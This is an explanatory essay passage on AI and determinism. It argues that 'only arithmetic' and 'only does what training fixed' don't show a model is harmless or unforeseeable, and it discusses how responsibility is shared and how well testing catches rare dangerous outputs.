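**"It is only matrix multiplication."** This is not quite true, because a network that only multiplied matrices could replace all its layers with a single one:

W₂·(W₁·x) = (W₂·W₁)·x

ReLUs and similar functions keep a neural network's layers from collapsing into a single matrix multiplication, so "it is only arithmetic" is more accurate than "it is only matrix multiplication." The arithmetic and the inputs alone determine the output. People often conclude from this that the model can't plan, understand or do harm, but that conclusion requires the further premise that nothing made of simple arithmetic can do these things.

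That premise is false for some abilities. Each cell in the Game of Life responds only to the number of live neighbours, yet John Conway, the game's inventor, proved that a suitable arrangement of cells can carry out any computation. It is much harder to say whether arithmetic can produce consciousness. Bedau says that even good evidence that consciousness is weakly emergent would leave some of the philosophical puzzles unsolved. But we can test whether a model can break into a computer without first settling what consciousness is.

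When training ends, the model's weights are fixed, and they determine the output for each combination of input, arithmetic and seed. In that sense, the model "only does what training fixed". But people often take this to mean that the model will only do what its trainers intended, or what it did in its training examples. That conclusion would need evidence that the trainers' goals or the examples also determine the model's behaviour on new inputs.

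The loan network's single training step also changed an output that the trainer hadn't considered. After training, a user's unusual prompt or false information from a website helps determine the output as much as the weights do. The fact that initial conditions and laws fix the output doesn't alone tell us how to divide responsibility among the developer, the user and the website's owner.

The fact that a network's output was determined doesn't support the claim that nobody could have known it would be harmful. If the weights, input, arithmetic and seed fixed the output, someone who had all of them could have derived it by running a copy. The claim is true only if nobody could have had this information in time, or if deriving the output would have taken too much computation.

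What people were supposed to know also matters. A developer may not be able to predict which conversation will go wrong but can still estimate how often conversations do. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 independent and representative conversations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, though it will probably miss a much rarer answer. Similarly, in Hempel and Oppenheim's car example, nobody can say exactly when a worn tyre will burst, but a driver can know that driving fast on one is dangerous.

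The opposite accusation is that the developers must have known the outcome because it was determined. This also needs another premise, which is that they knew which input to try or had a practical method that covered that input.
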